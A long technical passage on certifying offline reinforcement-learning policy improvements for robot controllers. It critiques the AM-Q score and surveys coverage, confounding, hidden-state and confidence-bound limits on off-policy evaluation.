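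A positive difference in AM-Q scores does not guarantee that a candidate policy is better, even if the bound from Lei and colleagues is correct. They argue that this bound lets AM-Q replace BPPO's real trials and still guarantee steady improvement. But if each score can be off by up to B, then by the margin rule a candidate must lead by more than 2B before its real score is certain to be higher. For the kitchen tasks in the table, it must lead by more than 0.6 on a scale of 4. Accepting every positive difference is safe only if the model makes no errors that affect the score.

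The theorem also uses the same Q̂ in both scores, so it doesn't cover errors in the Q-function. It doesn't connect the score to the policy's return either, and that connection can fail completely.

### A perfect model can still pick the wrong policy

Suppose the arm is holding a part over the tray. Releasing it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Waiting earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. With γ = 0.99, Q\* is 1 for releasing and 0.99 for waiting, because the best policy would release the part one step later.

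One controller releases the part immediately and has a return of 1, while another waits forever and has a return of 0. The releasing controller's rollout ends after one step, so its AM-Q score is 1. Over ten simulated steps, the waiting controller scores 10 × 0.99 = 9.9. AM-Q would therefore replace a controller that always succeeds with one that never releases the part. The model and Q-function in this example are exact, so better data would not help. Lengthening the rollout to 1,000 steps makes the problem worse by raising the waiting controller's score to 990.

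The cause is double counting. Each Q-value is already a forecast of all future reward, so adding the Q-values from successive steps counts the same future reward again and again. Using each candidate's own Q-function would catch the controller that never releases the part, since all its Q-values are 0. But a reward that arrives at step k would still count

1 + γ + … + γᵏ = (1 − γᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

times in the total. For a part released at the first step (k = 0), that is 1. For one released at the hundredth step it is 63, so the score would still favour the slower controller. Discounting the terms of the sum doesn't fix this either, because the waiting controller in the example would still score about 9.5.

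### Summing advantages instead

Each Q-value is the value of the state plus the advantage of the action. In the example, the state is worth 1 at every step, and waiting has an advantage of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Over ten steps, the state values add 10 to the waiting controller's score and the advantages subtract 0.1. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from staying in a good state.

If we drop the state values and discount the advantages, the test ranks the two controllers correctly. The releasing controller scores 0 because its action is optimal. The waiting controller scores −0.096 over ten steps and −1 with no step limit, which equals the difference between the two controllers' returns.

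This works for the same reason as the performance difference lemma, and it doesn't require Q̂ to be close to Q\*. Suppose only that Q̂(s, a) equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected V̂(s′), which is what the IQL regression for Q̂ aims for. With an exact model, the intermediate values then cancel:

E[ Σ_{t<H} γᵗ (Q̂ − V̂)(s_t, a_t) ] = E[ Σ_{t<H} γᵗ r_t + γᴴ V̂(s_H) ] − E[ V̂(s_0) ].

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The other terms add the reward from H simulated steps to an estimated value for everything after them, as discussed in the previous section. The choice of τ matters only through V̂ at the end of the rollout, and its influence shrinks as the rollout gets longer.

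Uni-O4 could make this change without fitting anything new, because it already computes Q̂ − V̂ to train its policies. The new score would still depend on the accuracy of the model and both fitted functions, so it wouldn't guarantee that an accepted policy is better either. But if all three were exact and the rollout were long enough, the score would rank policies by their return.

### When the episode ends

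The waiting example assumes that the simulation stops when the task is finished, but a learned model needs a rule for when to stop. Tang and Wiens point out that a learned termination model needs a threshold on the predicted probability of ending, and that setting a maximum rollout length instead is more common.

In the instructions for the *Uni-O4* code, Lei, He and colleagues (2024) say that for a new task, users can either add a termination function or leave it out and experiment with the number of rollout steps. They also suggest shortening the rollouts if the score becomes very large or unstable.

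Without a termination function, the simulation continues after the part is in the tray. The log contains no transitions from that point, so the model and the Q-function both have to extrapolate, and the comparison depends on values that no data have tested. If Q̂ is 1 at each of the nine extra steps, the releasing controller scores 10 and narrowly beats the waiting one, but if Q̂ is 0.9, the releasing controller scores 9.1 and loses.

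The advice on rollout length is sensible for getting a training run to work, but it creates another problem for certification. The ranking may change with rollout length, and the operator would be choosing between rankings after seeing the scores.

### How often the test was right

Lei and colleagues measured AM-Q's accuracy on simulated locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. While the algorithm trained, they also ran the policies in the simulator itself and treated those results as the truth. AM-Q was correct about 80% of the time. With an allowance for estimation error, accuracy rose to about 95%. The main text gives the allowance as 20% and the appendix as 25%.

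Lei and colleagues report only the test's overall accuracy, and an accuracy of 80% doesn't determine how often the test approves a bad update. If 80 out of 100 updates are real improvements, a rule that accepts everything is right 80% of the time and approves all 20 bad updates. If only 50 are improvements and the test errs equally often on good and bad updates, it approves 10 of the 50 bad ones, a false approval rate of 20%. That is four times what a certificate with δ = 0.05 allows.

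The higher figure of 95% is hard to use for certification. If the allowance means that a wrong choice counts as right when the two policies are within 20% of each other, some accepted updates are worse. Each accepted policy also becomes the next baseline, so small losses can accumulate. After five accepted updates that each lose 5%, the policy has lost 23%.

The score also suits locomotion tasks. The robot receives reward continuously for moving forward, so a policy that receives a steady c per step has a Q-value of about c/(1 − γ) at every step. Summing each policy's own Q-values would rank such policies correctly by c. In the hopping and walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes are better. An accuracy of 80% on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as placing a part, where a good controller finishes quickly.

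Uni-O4 did well as a training algorithm without BPPO's real trials. Its normalised scores on 20 simulated tasks totalled 1,322, compared with 1,253 for BPPO. Most of the difference came from locomotion, and BPPO was slightly ahead on tasks with a robotic hand. But Uni-O4 also starts from four different imitation policies, while BPPO starts from one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AM-Q. The process also wasn't entirely offline, because for most of these tasks Lei and colleagues describe choosing the two or three policies with the highest AM-Q scores and trying them in the environment.

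### A trial on a four-legged robot

Lei and colleagues also used AM-Q with a real four-legged robot. They trained a controller in simulation on flat ground, then put the robot on a latex mattress, where its feet sank and it tended to fall. They recorded one hour of movement (180,000 time steps at 50 per second) and used Uni-O4 to improve the controller from that data. The improved controller crossed the mattress at about 0.8 metres per second. In five trials per method, it earned clearly higher average returns than a controller trained with IQL and one trained in many randomised simulations.

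The AM-Q rollouts for this robot lasted 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. Such short rollouts keep the model's error from building up, but a fall that develops over several seconds can affect the score only through Q̂. The final controller was a real improvement at low speed, but when Lei and colleagues commanded a higher speed, it performed badly and crashed. It needed another 100,000 steps of learning on the real robot to reach 1.6 metres per second.

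The trial supports the training method as a whole. It doesn't show how many of the updates AM-Q accepted were improvements, or what would have happened if the algorithm had accepted every proposed update.

### RL-100 and the 5% threshold

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used AM-Q for robot arms that fold towels and boxes, pour, unscrew nuts and handle oranges for juicing. The two projects share a lead author and a senior author. RL-100 first trains a diffusion policy on human demonstrations. The policy produces each movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. RL-100 then uses AM-Q to decide which offline updates to keep.

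RL-100 accepts an update only if its score is at least 5% higher than the current policy's. This protects against small random differences, but the 5% threshold isn't based on the size of the model's error. In the waiting example, the bad controller's score is almost ten times the good one's, so the bad controller passes easily.

A percentage threshold also depends on where the reward scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. Suppose the current policy scores 100 over 100 steps and the candidate scores 106, so the candidate passes. In a task that never ends early, adding 0.1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is better. But at γ = 0.99 it raises every Q-value by 10, so the scores become 1,100 and 1,106. The same rule now rejects the candidate because its lead is only 0.5%.

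All but one of the RL-100 tasks have the reward structure that causes the problem in the waiting example, where success earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Lei and colleagues add a small penalty for each step to encourage speed, but waiting still scores higher than releasing the part. With a penalty of 0.01, releasing the part scores 0.99 and waiting for ten steps scores 9.7.

The finished RL-100 controllers nevertheless became faster. A successful box fold took 832 steps, compared with 1,266 for a policy that only imitated the demonstrations from camera images. One likely reason is that the training updates use advantages, which do penalise waiting, so training rarely produces a controller that waits. The finished controllers had also learned from real trials in a last stage of training.

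Across eight tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.8% for the stronger imitation policy to 91.8% after the offline stage. The largest gain was in box folding, from 48% to 96%. The final stage of online learning brought the average to 100%.

But "offline" means something different here than in the arm operator's problem. After each round of offline training, the team ran the improved policy on the real robot, added the new episodes to the dataset and trained again. The offline stage used an average of 572 such episodes per task on top of 126 human demonstrations, which made the final dataset more than five times its original size. The team also retrained the imitation policy on the larger dataset in each round. Much of the gain could come from the extra data, from including the improved policies' own attempts, or from retraining the imitation policy.

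Running the same training without AM-Q would help separate these effects. RL-100 varies five other parts of the system, such as the type of camera data and the noise in the diffusion process, but never removes the test. Uni-O4 doesn't report this comparison either. Its closest experiment changes the Q-function, which affects both the AM-Q score and the training updates, so it can't show what the test contributes.

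### Using AM-Q to filter updates

AM-Q makes most sense as a low-compute filter during training. If it wrongly rejects an update, the algorithm keeps its current policy and tries again after another 100 gradient steps. If it wrongly accepts one, later updates may undo the damage, and a real trial before deployment can catch remaining errors. Under those conditions, 80% accuracy can be useful, especially if the test rejects the occasional update that would ruin the policy. It can do that only when the model predicts the failure or Q̂ gives low values to the states that lead to it.

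Anyone who uses the test this way should also compute the discounted sum of advantages on the same simulated rollouts, which takes almost no extra work. If one policy has the higher raw score but the other has the higher sum of advantages, the first may be scoring well because it spends more time in good states.

AM-Q doesn't settle whether to deploy the final controller, because it compares each update with the policy just before it. In Uni-O4's simulated tasks, the first policy is an imitation of the logged behaviour. An imitation can perform worse than the policy it copies, so even after a series of real improvements, the final policy could still be worse than the controller that produced the data. On the four-legged robot, however, the updates started from the controller that collected the log.

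The arm operator has a good estimate of the old controller's return from the log, but an AM-Q score is on a different scale. If the old controller placed 80% of its parts and the new one has an AM-Q score of 640, the operator doesn't know which is better.

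## What must the data contain for any certificate to be possible?

For some logs and candidate policies, no method can certify an improvement, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose two environments would produce logs with the same distribution, but the candidate beats the old controller in only one. A certification method may approve the candidate with probability at most δ in the environment where it is no better. Because the logs have the same distribution in both, the method also approves the candidate with probability at most δ in the environment where it is better.

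### Actions that the log never contains

In the simplest case, the new controller takes an action that the old one never took. Suppose the robot arm chooses only between a light and a firm grip. On small parts, the old controller uses each grip half the time. The light grip succeeds 70% of the time and the firm one 90%, so the controller places 80% of small parts. On large parts, it always grips lightly and places 40%. The new controller always grips firmly, but the log has no record of a firm grip on a large part, so the new controller's success rate on large parts could be anything from 0 to 100%.

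| Share of large parts | Old controller | New controller, if firm grips on large parts always fail | New controller, if they always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 81% | 91% |
| 20% | 72% | 72% | 92% |
| 30% | 68% | 63% | 93% |

If 10% of parts are large, the new controller wins even in the worst case, so enough data can certify it. If 20% or more are large, no amount of data can certify it, even if the firm grip would work well. Wang proves in general that when the old controller never takes some of the candidate's actions, a certificate is possible only if the candidate still wins when each of those actions gets the worst possible reward. The economist Charles Manski used the same worst case in 1990 to bound quantities that data determine only partly. In a sequence of decisions, the state after an unlogged action is also unknown, so the worst case extends to all later rewards.

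An operator can narrow the range by making an assumption about the missing rewards. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) splits a policy's value into a component that the log determines and one that it doesn't, then bounds the second by assuming that rewards change smoothly. Suppose small parts measure up to 60 mm, large parts measure 80 mm, and the firm grip still succeeds 90% of the time at 60 mm. If its success rate falls by at most 1 percentage point per millimetre, it is at least 70% on large parts. With 30% large parts, the new controller then places at least 84% of all parts, which beats the old controller's 68%. If the rate could fall by 4 points per millimetre, the guarantee drops to 66%, which is too low to show an improvement. The log contains no firm grips on parts wider than 60 mm, so the limit on how fast the rate falls has to come from knowledge of the gripper.

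Another common response is to drop the cases without data. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes the population under evaluation. Without the large parts, the new controller wins by 90% to 80%, but this result applies only to small parts.

### The concentrability coefficient

Thin coverage is more common than no coverage. The concentrability coefficient C from the error bound for fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) measures how thin the coverage is. It is the largest value of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the share of logged transitions that start with state s and action a. In a fixed-horizon problem, the analyst computes this ratio separately for each time step and takes the largest value across all steps.

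Suppose an arm starts aligned, "continue" keeps it aligned, and "adjust" misaligns it permanently. The new controller always continues, while the old one chooses either command with equal probability. The old controller is therefore still aligned and continuing at step h in only one run out of 2ʰ. The new controller does this in every run, so C is 2ᴴ over H steps, which is 1,024 for ten steps and about a million for twenty.

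Now suppose a misaligned arm realigns itself half the time. Under the old controller, the arm is then aligned in half of all runs at every step after the first, and C never exceeds 4. The importance weight of a matching run is 2ᴴ in both versions. Methods that pool records by state therefore improve on importance weighting only if the old controller keeps returning to the states that matter.

If the arm behaves the same way at every step, it can also help to pool the steps and use discounted occupancies for both controllers. C is then 1 + 1/(1 − γ), or 101 at γ = 0.99, even when misalignment is permanent.

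*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) explains why C sets a minimum on the data when every state has to be learned separately. If the reward is either +1 or −1 at the state and action where the ratio is largest, and zero everywhere else, only a logged visit there can settle which it is. The first such visit takes at least C samples on average. In the twenty-step example with permanent misalignment, the operator would need about a million runs to see the last step once.

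Evaluating a single candidate requires a log that covers that candidate's occupancy. Much of the theory assumes that the same C bounds the ratio for every possible policy, which can be a far stronger condition. If an arm can be in any of 1,000 positions, and for each position some controller is certain to be there at step ten, C must be at least 1,000, because the log's probabilities for the positions at that step can't sum to more than one.

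Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that driving data should not contain many cars going off cliffs. Their algorithm for linear function classes needs good coverage only of the policy it has to match. But weaker coverage makes errors in the function class more harmful. The loss can grow with the square root of the inherent Bellman error, so an error of 0.0001 could produce a loss on the order of 0.01. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this square root in general.

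### Coverage plus a correct function class

FQE can diverge even when the data has good coverage and the function class contains the true Q-function. When there are very many states, these two conditions don't guarantee that any other method will work with a practical amount of data either.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems in which C is at most 16 for all policies and the function class has only two functions, yet contains the Q-function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) transitions to learn a good policy, where S is the number of states. If the states are 10¹⁸ possible camera images, that is a million times the constant, and a real camera can produce far more images. The result extends to evaluating a given policy, and to horizons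 of only three steps.

States rarely repeat in a large state space, which is part of the difficulty. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives an example. One opening command leads to a random image from group A and the other to a random image from group B. Each group then leads to its own final position. Both positions are worth the same to a perfect controller, but the log identifies the rewarded action only for the position reached from group B. The learner therefore needs to know which command leads to group B.

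Some logged transitions connect a command to an image, and others connect an image to a final position. Every function in the class gives all the images the same value, so the class doesn't help distinguish them. The learner therefore needs the same image to appear in both kinds of record, which takes about √S transitions by the birthday paradox. The only other evidence is a difference Δ in the immediate rewards of the two commands, which takes about 1/Δ² samples to detect.

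This example satisfies Bellman completeness for the best policy's Q-function, and the log covers the best policy well. So a learner can estimate the optimal values almost exactly and still fail to identify which policy is safe to deploy. This result applies to choosing a policy, but completeness and coverage are enough for evaluating a given candidate, as the analysis of FQE showed.

Complete trajectories would connect the two halves of this example, but Jia and colleagues prove that they do not remove the problem for evaluation if the class is only known to contain the candidate's own Q-function. They show how to convert any hard problem with single transitions from one behaviour policy into a hard problem with whole trajectories.

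They explain that an analyst has to treat two states as one if no function in the class separates them and neither appears twice in the log. The merged state then combines the two in the proportions in which the old controller visited them. If the candidate would visit them in different proportions, the merged model predicts that it will reach states it would never actually reach, and the log may barely cover those states. In one of their examples, the ordinary coefficient grows no faster than H³, but the merged model's coefficient, which determines how much data is needed, grows exponentially with H.

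### When whole trajectories do help

In October 2025 there was a positive result. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume that the Q-function of every memoryless policy is linear in d known features, that the log covers every policy with coefficient C, and that the analyst has whole trajectories and knows the behaviour policy. Up to logarithmic factors, they can then estimate a candidate's return to within ε from

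n ≈ C⁵H⁷d³/ε²

trajectories, however many states there are.

| Result | What the function class contains | Coverage | Data | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Q-functions of all policies | All policies | Single transitions | At least order S^(1/3) |
| Jia and colleagues | The candidate's Q-function | The candidate | Whole trajectories | Exponential in H |
| Tkachuk and colleagues (2025) | Q-functions of all policies, linear in known features | All policies | Whole trajectories, known behaviour policy | Order C⁵H⁷d³/ε² |

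These results are consistent because each negative result lacks a condition that the positive one uses. Foster and colleagues' problem remains hard for linear functions, but their log consists of separate transitions rather than trajectories. Jia and colleagues allow trajectories but assume nothing about the Q-functions of other policies.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024), an earlier paper on learning policies, explains why both ingredients matter. If all Q-functions are linear, the Bellman update can fail to be linear only because of states where the choice of action hardly matters. The paper's algorithm skips those states and adds up the rewards until the next state where the choice does matter. Computing that sum requires trajectories rather than separate transitions.

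With C = 4, H = 50, ten features and an allowed error of 1 on a scale of 0 to 50, the formula still requires about 8 × 10¹⁷ runs, ignoring constant factors. Doubling C multiplies this number by 32. The result establishes that evaluation is possible without separate data for every state, but it requires too many runs for an operator to base a certificate on it.

### Unrecorded causes of the logged actions

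So far we have assumed that the log contains everything that influenced the old controller's choices. This is true if the controller was a program that read only logged sensors. It may be false if people drove the arm for some of the year, since they may have slowed down for parts that looked slippery without recording why. In the stroke registry from the first section, the researchers attributed an apparent gain to this kind of confounding.

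Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, assume that an unrecorded cause can change the odds of one action over another by at most a factor of Γ at each decision. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding.

In one example, a hidden coin toss decides the outcome and the actions have no effect. When the coin shows heads, which means success, the old policy is somewhat more likely to choose action 1 at every step. With Γ = 1.5 and unlimited data, the estimated success rate of always choosing action 1 is 55% for a single decision, 88% for ten decisions and 98% for twenty, while the true rate is 50%. The estimate is too high because runs that match the candidate's actions are more likely to be runs with heads, and this bias grows with each additional decision.

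Even slight confounding at every step can make an estimate useless for long sequences. Namkoong and colleagues get informative bounds by assuming that confounding affects only one known decision, such as the first choice of antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. A simple lower bound divides a positive estimate by Γ. If the new controller has an estimated success rate of 88% and the old one succeeds 80% of the time, that bound no longer proves an improvement once Γ reaches 1.1. The paper's tighter method searches for the worst distribution of outcomes consistent with the log and Γ, which reduces to a regression problem for each action.

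In a sepsis simulation with a true Γ of 5, the tighter method showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bound showed this only up to 1.75. Γ can't be estimated from the log, and Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the people who made the decisions. For a certificate, the operator should choose a limit on Γ before seeing the results and approve the candidate only if the lower bound on its value at that limit is still higher than the old controller's value.

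### Hidden states and controllers with memory

The recorded observation may not be the full state. For example, a camera may not show whether a part is slipping inside the gripper. The analyst can then treat the entire history as the state, but histories almost never repeat, and the concentrability coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon.

*Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) shows that learned models have an advantage over FQE for history-dependent policies. Suppose two candidates behave identically except after an unbroken series of "left" commands, when one turns left and earns 1 and the other turns right and earns 0. The old controller chooses left or right by coin toss at every step. FQE evaluates a candidate's actions only on histories in the log, so it can't distinguish the two until the log contains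 that unbroken series. With 20-step runs, that takes about half a million of them. An analyst who simulates each candidate in an accurate model sees the difference immediately.

Zhang and Jiang proved that, given good coverage and a model class that contains the true model, a maximum-likelihood model needs only a polynomial amount of data if each observation is informative about the hidden state. The same holds if a series of later observations is informative and the old controller has no memory. They conjectured that evaluation would be intractable if the old controller has memory and only a series of observations reveals the state. Two papers proved this conjecture in the autumn of 2026.

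*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) uses a corridor with two lanes that look the same. At each step a controller can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that moves it to a specified lane. The only unknown is which lane the first "continue" leads to. One lane gives a reward of 1 at the end with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. The candidate policy always continues, so its return depends entirely on which lane that is.

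The old controller takes every action at least a sixth of the time and spends at least a third of its runs in each lane. But once it passes through a gate, its lane no longer depends on the first step, and the rest of the run contains no information about the candidate's return. Only runs that never pass through a gate are informative, and their share shrinks by a third with each extra step.

| Steps per run | Logged runs for the best possible estimator to be right 90% of the time |
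|---|---|
| 4 | 43 |
| 12 | 1,110 |
| 24 | 143,982 |

If the operator could run the candidate itself, seven runs would be enough at any length.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing After Overwriting*, use a similar mechanism to prove even faster growth, of order 4^(H−1). They also show that the problem disappears if, for each model under consideration, some function of the logged observations and actions averages to the candidate's remaining value after every possible history, without varying too much. It isn't enough for this to hold on average over histories. Alternatively, the operator can record the relevant evidence before a reset erases it. For the arm, that could mean logging the grip force before every release. If the force sensor has an unknown bias, the operator also needs some readings in a known condition to calibrate it.

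Certificates face a similar limit. Wang shows that if the environment may depend on the whole history, each run provides evidence at most proportional to the candidate policy's probability of taking the logged actions.

### Changes after logging

A log also can't rule out later changes in the environment. Suppose worn pads reduce the firm grip's success rate on small parts from 90% to 65%, while the light grip still succeeds 70% of the time. A controller that always grips small parts firmly is then worse than one that alternates between the two grips, even though the certificate was correct for the arm as it was when the log was recorded.

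The operator can compare the old controller's results from the first and last months of the log. A difference is a warning that conditions may have changed, but the comparison may miss a change that affects only actions the old controller rarely took. The operator has to use information from outside the log to decide how much future change to allow for. If a change could move each policy's success rate by up to 3 points, the candidate needs an extra lead of 6 points, because its rate could fall by 3 while the old controller's rises by 3.

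### Checks to run before evaluating

Some coverage problems show up in quantities that the operator can compute beforehand. Steier combines three of them in a deployment gate. For each time step, a classifier learns to distinguish logged state-action pairs from those in simulated rollouts of the candidate. Its predictions give an estimate ŵ of the ratio d^π/μ for each logged pair. The effective sample size is

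ESS = (Σŵ)² / Σŵ².

If 100 of 10,000 logged pairs have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of zero, the effective sample size is 100. The gate also computes leverage scores, which measure how much a linear regression relies on each data point. A candidate passes if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5.

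Steier illustrates the gate with a 10 × 10 grid and 5,000 runs of a random policy. The effective sample size is 74, the weight percentile 115 and the leverage percentile 0.81, so the candidate fails all three tests. After 200 more runs near the poorly covered regions, the values are 312, 21 and 0.42, and the candidate passes. But those extra runs use the candidate with some random actions added, the kind of trial the arm's operator wants to avoid. The thresholds are practical defaults, and Steier lists a coverage test with known error rates as an open problem.

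The gate can also pass a candidate that no method could certify. The earlier arm, with 30% large parts and a log of 1,000 runs, is an example. About 350 runs contain a firm grip on a small part and have a weight of 2, and the others have a weight of 0. The effective sample size is 350, no weight exceeds 2, and with a separate feature for each combination of size and grip, the leverage scores are tiny. All three tests pass because they use only logged pairs, and the log contains no firm grips on large parts.

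Two more checks would catch this. The first is to average the weights over the log. Correct weights average 1 if the log covers everything the candidate does. Here they average 0.7, so 30% of the candidate's behaviour has no data. The second is to compute leverage at the candidate's own states and actions, where a combination that never occurs in the log would have high leverage. Both checks still depend on the learned model to predict where the candidate would go. If the model wrongly predicts that the gripper never drops a part, they won't test coverage of the states that follow a drop.

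None of these checks detects an unrecorded cause or a future change, and they can also fail when states are hidden. In Jajoo's corridor with 24 steps and 2,000 logged runs, the step-by-step effective sample size is always at least about 330 and the weights are at most about 6, so the candidate passes. Yet even the best possible estimator would be wrong at least 45% of the time. Computing the effective sample size from whole runs would reveal the problem, because the log would probably contain no run that matches the candidate throughout. But it would also reject the one-state coin-tossing example from the first section, where a thousand runs were plenty. The appropriate version depends on whether the recorded state is complete, which neither version tests.

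## How is an estimate turned into a valid test of improvement?

Suppose the old controller placed 60% of its parts over 2,000 logged episodes, and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) or a learned model estimates that the new one would place 68%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is 0.011 for the old controller and 0.015 for the new one. If the two errors are independent, the estimated gain has a standard error of √(0.011² + 0.015²) = 0.0186. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the gain is then

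0.08 − 1.645 × 0.0186 = 0.049.

Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but evaluation bias still could. If the estimator overstates the new controller's success rate by 0.049 or more, the data no longer show an improvement. The certificate is valid only if the operator has good reason to believe that the bias is below 0.049.

This condition is hard to meet. For a 50-step task, Lobel and Parr's overlap argument guarantees a bias below 0.049 only if the model's L1 error is at most about 0.002 at every step.

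The independence assumption also matters, because both estimates come from the same log and their errors may be correlated. In the worst case, the errors always have opposite signs, the standard errors add up to 0.026, and the lower bound drops to 0.037. The operator can avoid the assumption by resampling whole episodes and recomputing the gain each time.

### Sampling intervals leave out the bias

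More data doesn't fix a biased estimator. Suppose the new controller is exactly as good as the old one, and the operator approves it whenever the 95% lower bound on the gain is above zero.

| Bias in favour of the new controller | False approvals with 2,000 episodes | False approvals with 8,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 28% |
| 0.02 | 28% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 85% | Over 99.9% |

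Four times as much data halves the standard error, so a smaller estimated gain is enough for approval, but the bias stays the same. The remedy is to choose an allowance for bias in advance and approve a controller only if the lower bound exceeds it. With an allowance of 0.02, the new controller in the example still passes.

Bootstrapping can't show how much to allow for bias. To bootstrap an estimate, the analyst draws 2,000 episodes from the log with replacement, refits the model or Q-function, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate would vary from one log to another. But every repetition uses the same kind of model and data, so they all have roughly the same bias.

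*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests a candidate policy in a simulator of sepsis treatment. The candidate's true return was −0.56, but bootstrapping a learned model gave a 95% interval from −0.50 to −0.28, entirely above the true value. If the behaviour policy's return had been −0.52, this interval would have supported replacing it with a worse policy. The same method's interval did contain the true value in an inventory problem, but one interval per problem is little evidence of how often the method fails.

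Botao Hao and colleagues showed in 2021 when bootstrapping FQE gives a valid confidence interval. The analyst has to resample whole episodes, because transitions within an episode depend on one another. The theory also assumes that the Q-functions are linear in known features, that the function class is Bellman complete, and that the log covers the candidate policy. Under these conditions, the interval's error rate approaches the intended rate as the number of episodes grows. Without completeness, the interval can shrink around the wrong value. In the earlier example where FQE treats time-outs as failures, it would shrink around 0.49, although the true return is 0.67.

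Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, tried using bootstrapped lower bounds to decide when to deploy a policy on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. In each round they collected 300 new episodes, trained on 20 and tested on the rest. They detected an improved policy by the fourth round with bounds from a learned model and from a doubly robust estimator, but never with weighted importance sampling. The results are averages over 40 repetitions, so they show when a bound typically passed the baseline but not how often it would do so wrongly. Radi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed δ.

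### Bounds from importance weights

A test based on importance weights needs no model or Q-function, so errors in these can't bias the evaluation. High-confidence off-policy evaluation (HCOPE) uses this approach to compute a lower bound on a candidate policy's return. Thomas and colleagues build their high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) method on HCOPE.

They first rescale the total reward R(τ) of each episode to lie between 0 and 1, then multiply it by the importance weight to get X = w(τ)R(τ). They cap each X at some value c, so that a few very large weights can't dominate the average. If X̄_c is the average of the capped values over n episodes and s_c their standard deviation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the candidate's return is at least

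X̄_c − s_c √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid for any c chosen in advance. A low cap discards evidence in the candidate's favour, while a high cap makes the last term large. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose c and compute the bound from the rest.

With 1,520 episodes and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.0057c. A cap of c = 15 makes this term 0.085, more than the estimated gain in the example above. Weights of that size are common. If the new controller is twice as likely as the old one to take the logged action at each of four steps, the weight is already 16.

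If rewards are nonnegative, the bound remains safe even when the candidate takes actions missing from the log. Importance weighting then underestimates the candidate's return, as if every episode with an unlogged action earned nothing. The remaining assumptions are that the operator knows the old policy's action probabilities, that the episodes are independent, and that the environment stays the same.

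Two approximate versions give tighter bounds. One uses Student's t-test, which treats the average of X as normally distributed. The other uses the BCa bootstrap, which corrects for bias and skewness. It corrects bias in the resampled averages but not errors caused by a wrong transition model.

Thomas and colleagues compared the three methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns. In 100,000 trials with an allowed error rate of 5%, the exact bound never failed. The t-test rarely failed with small samples, and its error rate approached 5% with larger ones. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% throughout. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) reports a larger simulation in which BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%, so BCa does not guarantee the allowed error rate even when the estimator is unbiased.

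### From a lower bound to a tested policy

HCPI also searches for the candidate policy. It uses a fifth of the log for training and the rest for testing. Using only the training data, it looks for a policy with a high estimated return among those likely to pass the test. It then tests that policy on the remaining data and returns either the policy or "No Solution Found". With little training data, the search tends to pick policies that have high estimated returns on that data but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the new policy with the old one and choosing the proportion by cross-validation.

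On Mountain Car, no policy change passed the test using the exact bound with 50 episodes, but improvements passed with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation was used. An incremental version deploys the policies that pass and keeps collecting data from them. With BCa bounds, this version could find improvements after as few as 50 episodes. The allowed rate of wrongly approved policies was 5%, and the actual rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero in a grid problem and a digital marketing problem.

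Thomas reports a larger marketing test with 100,000 episodes. The old policy's observed click rate was 0.00432, and the 95% lower bound on the new policy's rate was 0.00447. Thomas treats 0.00496 as the new policy's true rate. The test therefore established a gain of about 3.5%, when the actual gain was about 15%.

Both tests treat the baseline's estimated return as exact, which the margin rule doesn't allow. If each marketing episode had contained only one chance to click, the standard error of the old policy's rate would have been about 0.0002, larger than the margin of 0.00015. More chances per episode would reduce the standard error.

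In some problems the log doesn't record the reward, and people may find it easier to judge which of two behaviours is better than to score each one. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents POSTPI, an algorithm that learns a policy and tests it using only such preferences. The probability that it returns a policy worse than a chosen initial policy, under the unobserved true reward, is at most δ. The paper supports this with a theoretical analysis and with simulated control tasks in Safety Gymnasium. An operator who wants to replace an old controller has to choose that controller as the initial policy, and the guarantee still allows a new policy that performs only as well as the old one.

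### Using a model that may be wrong

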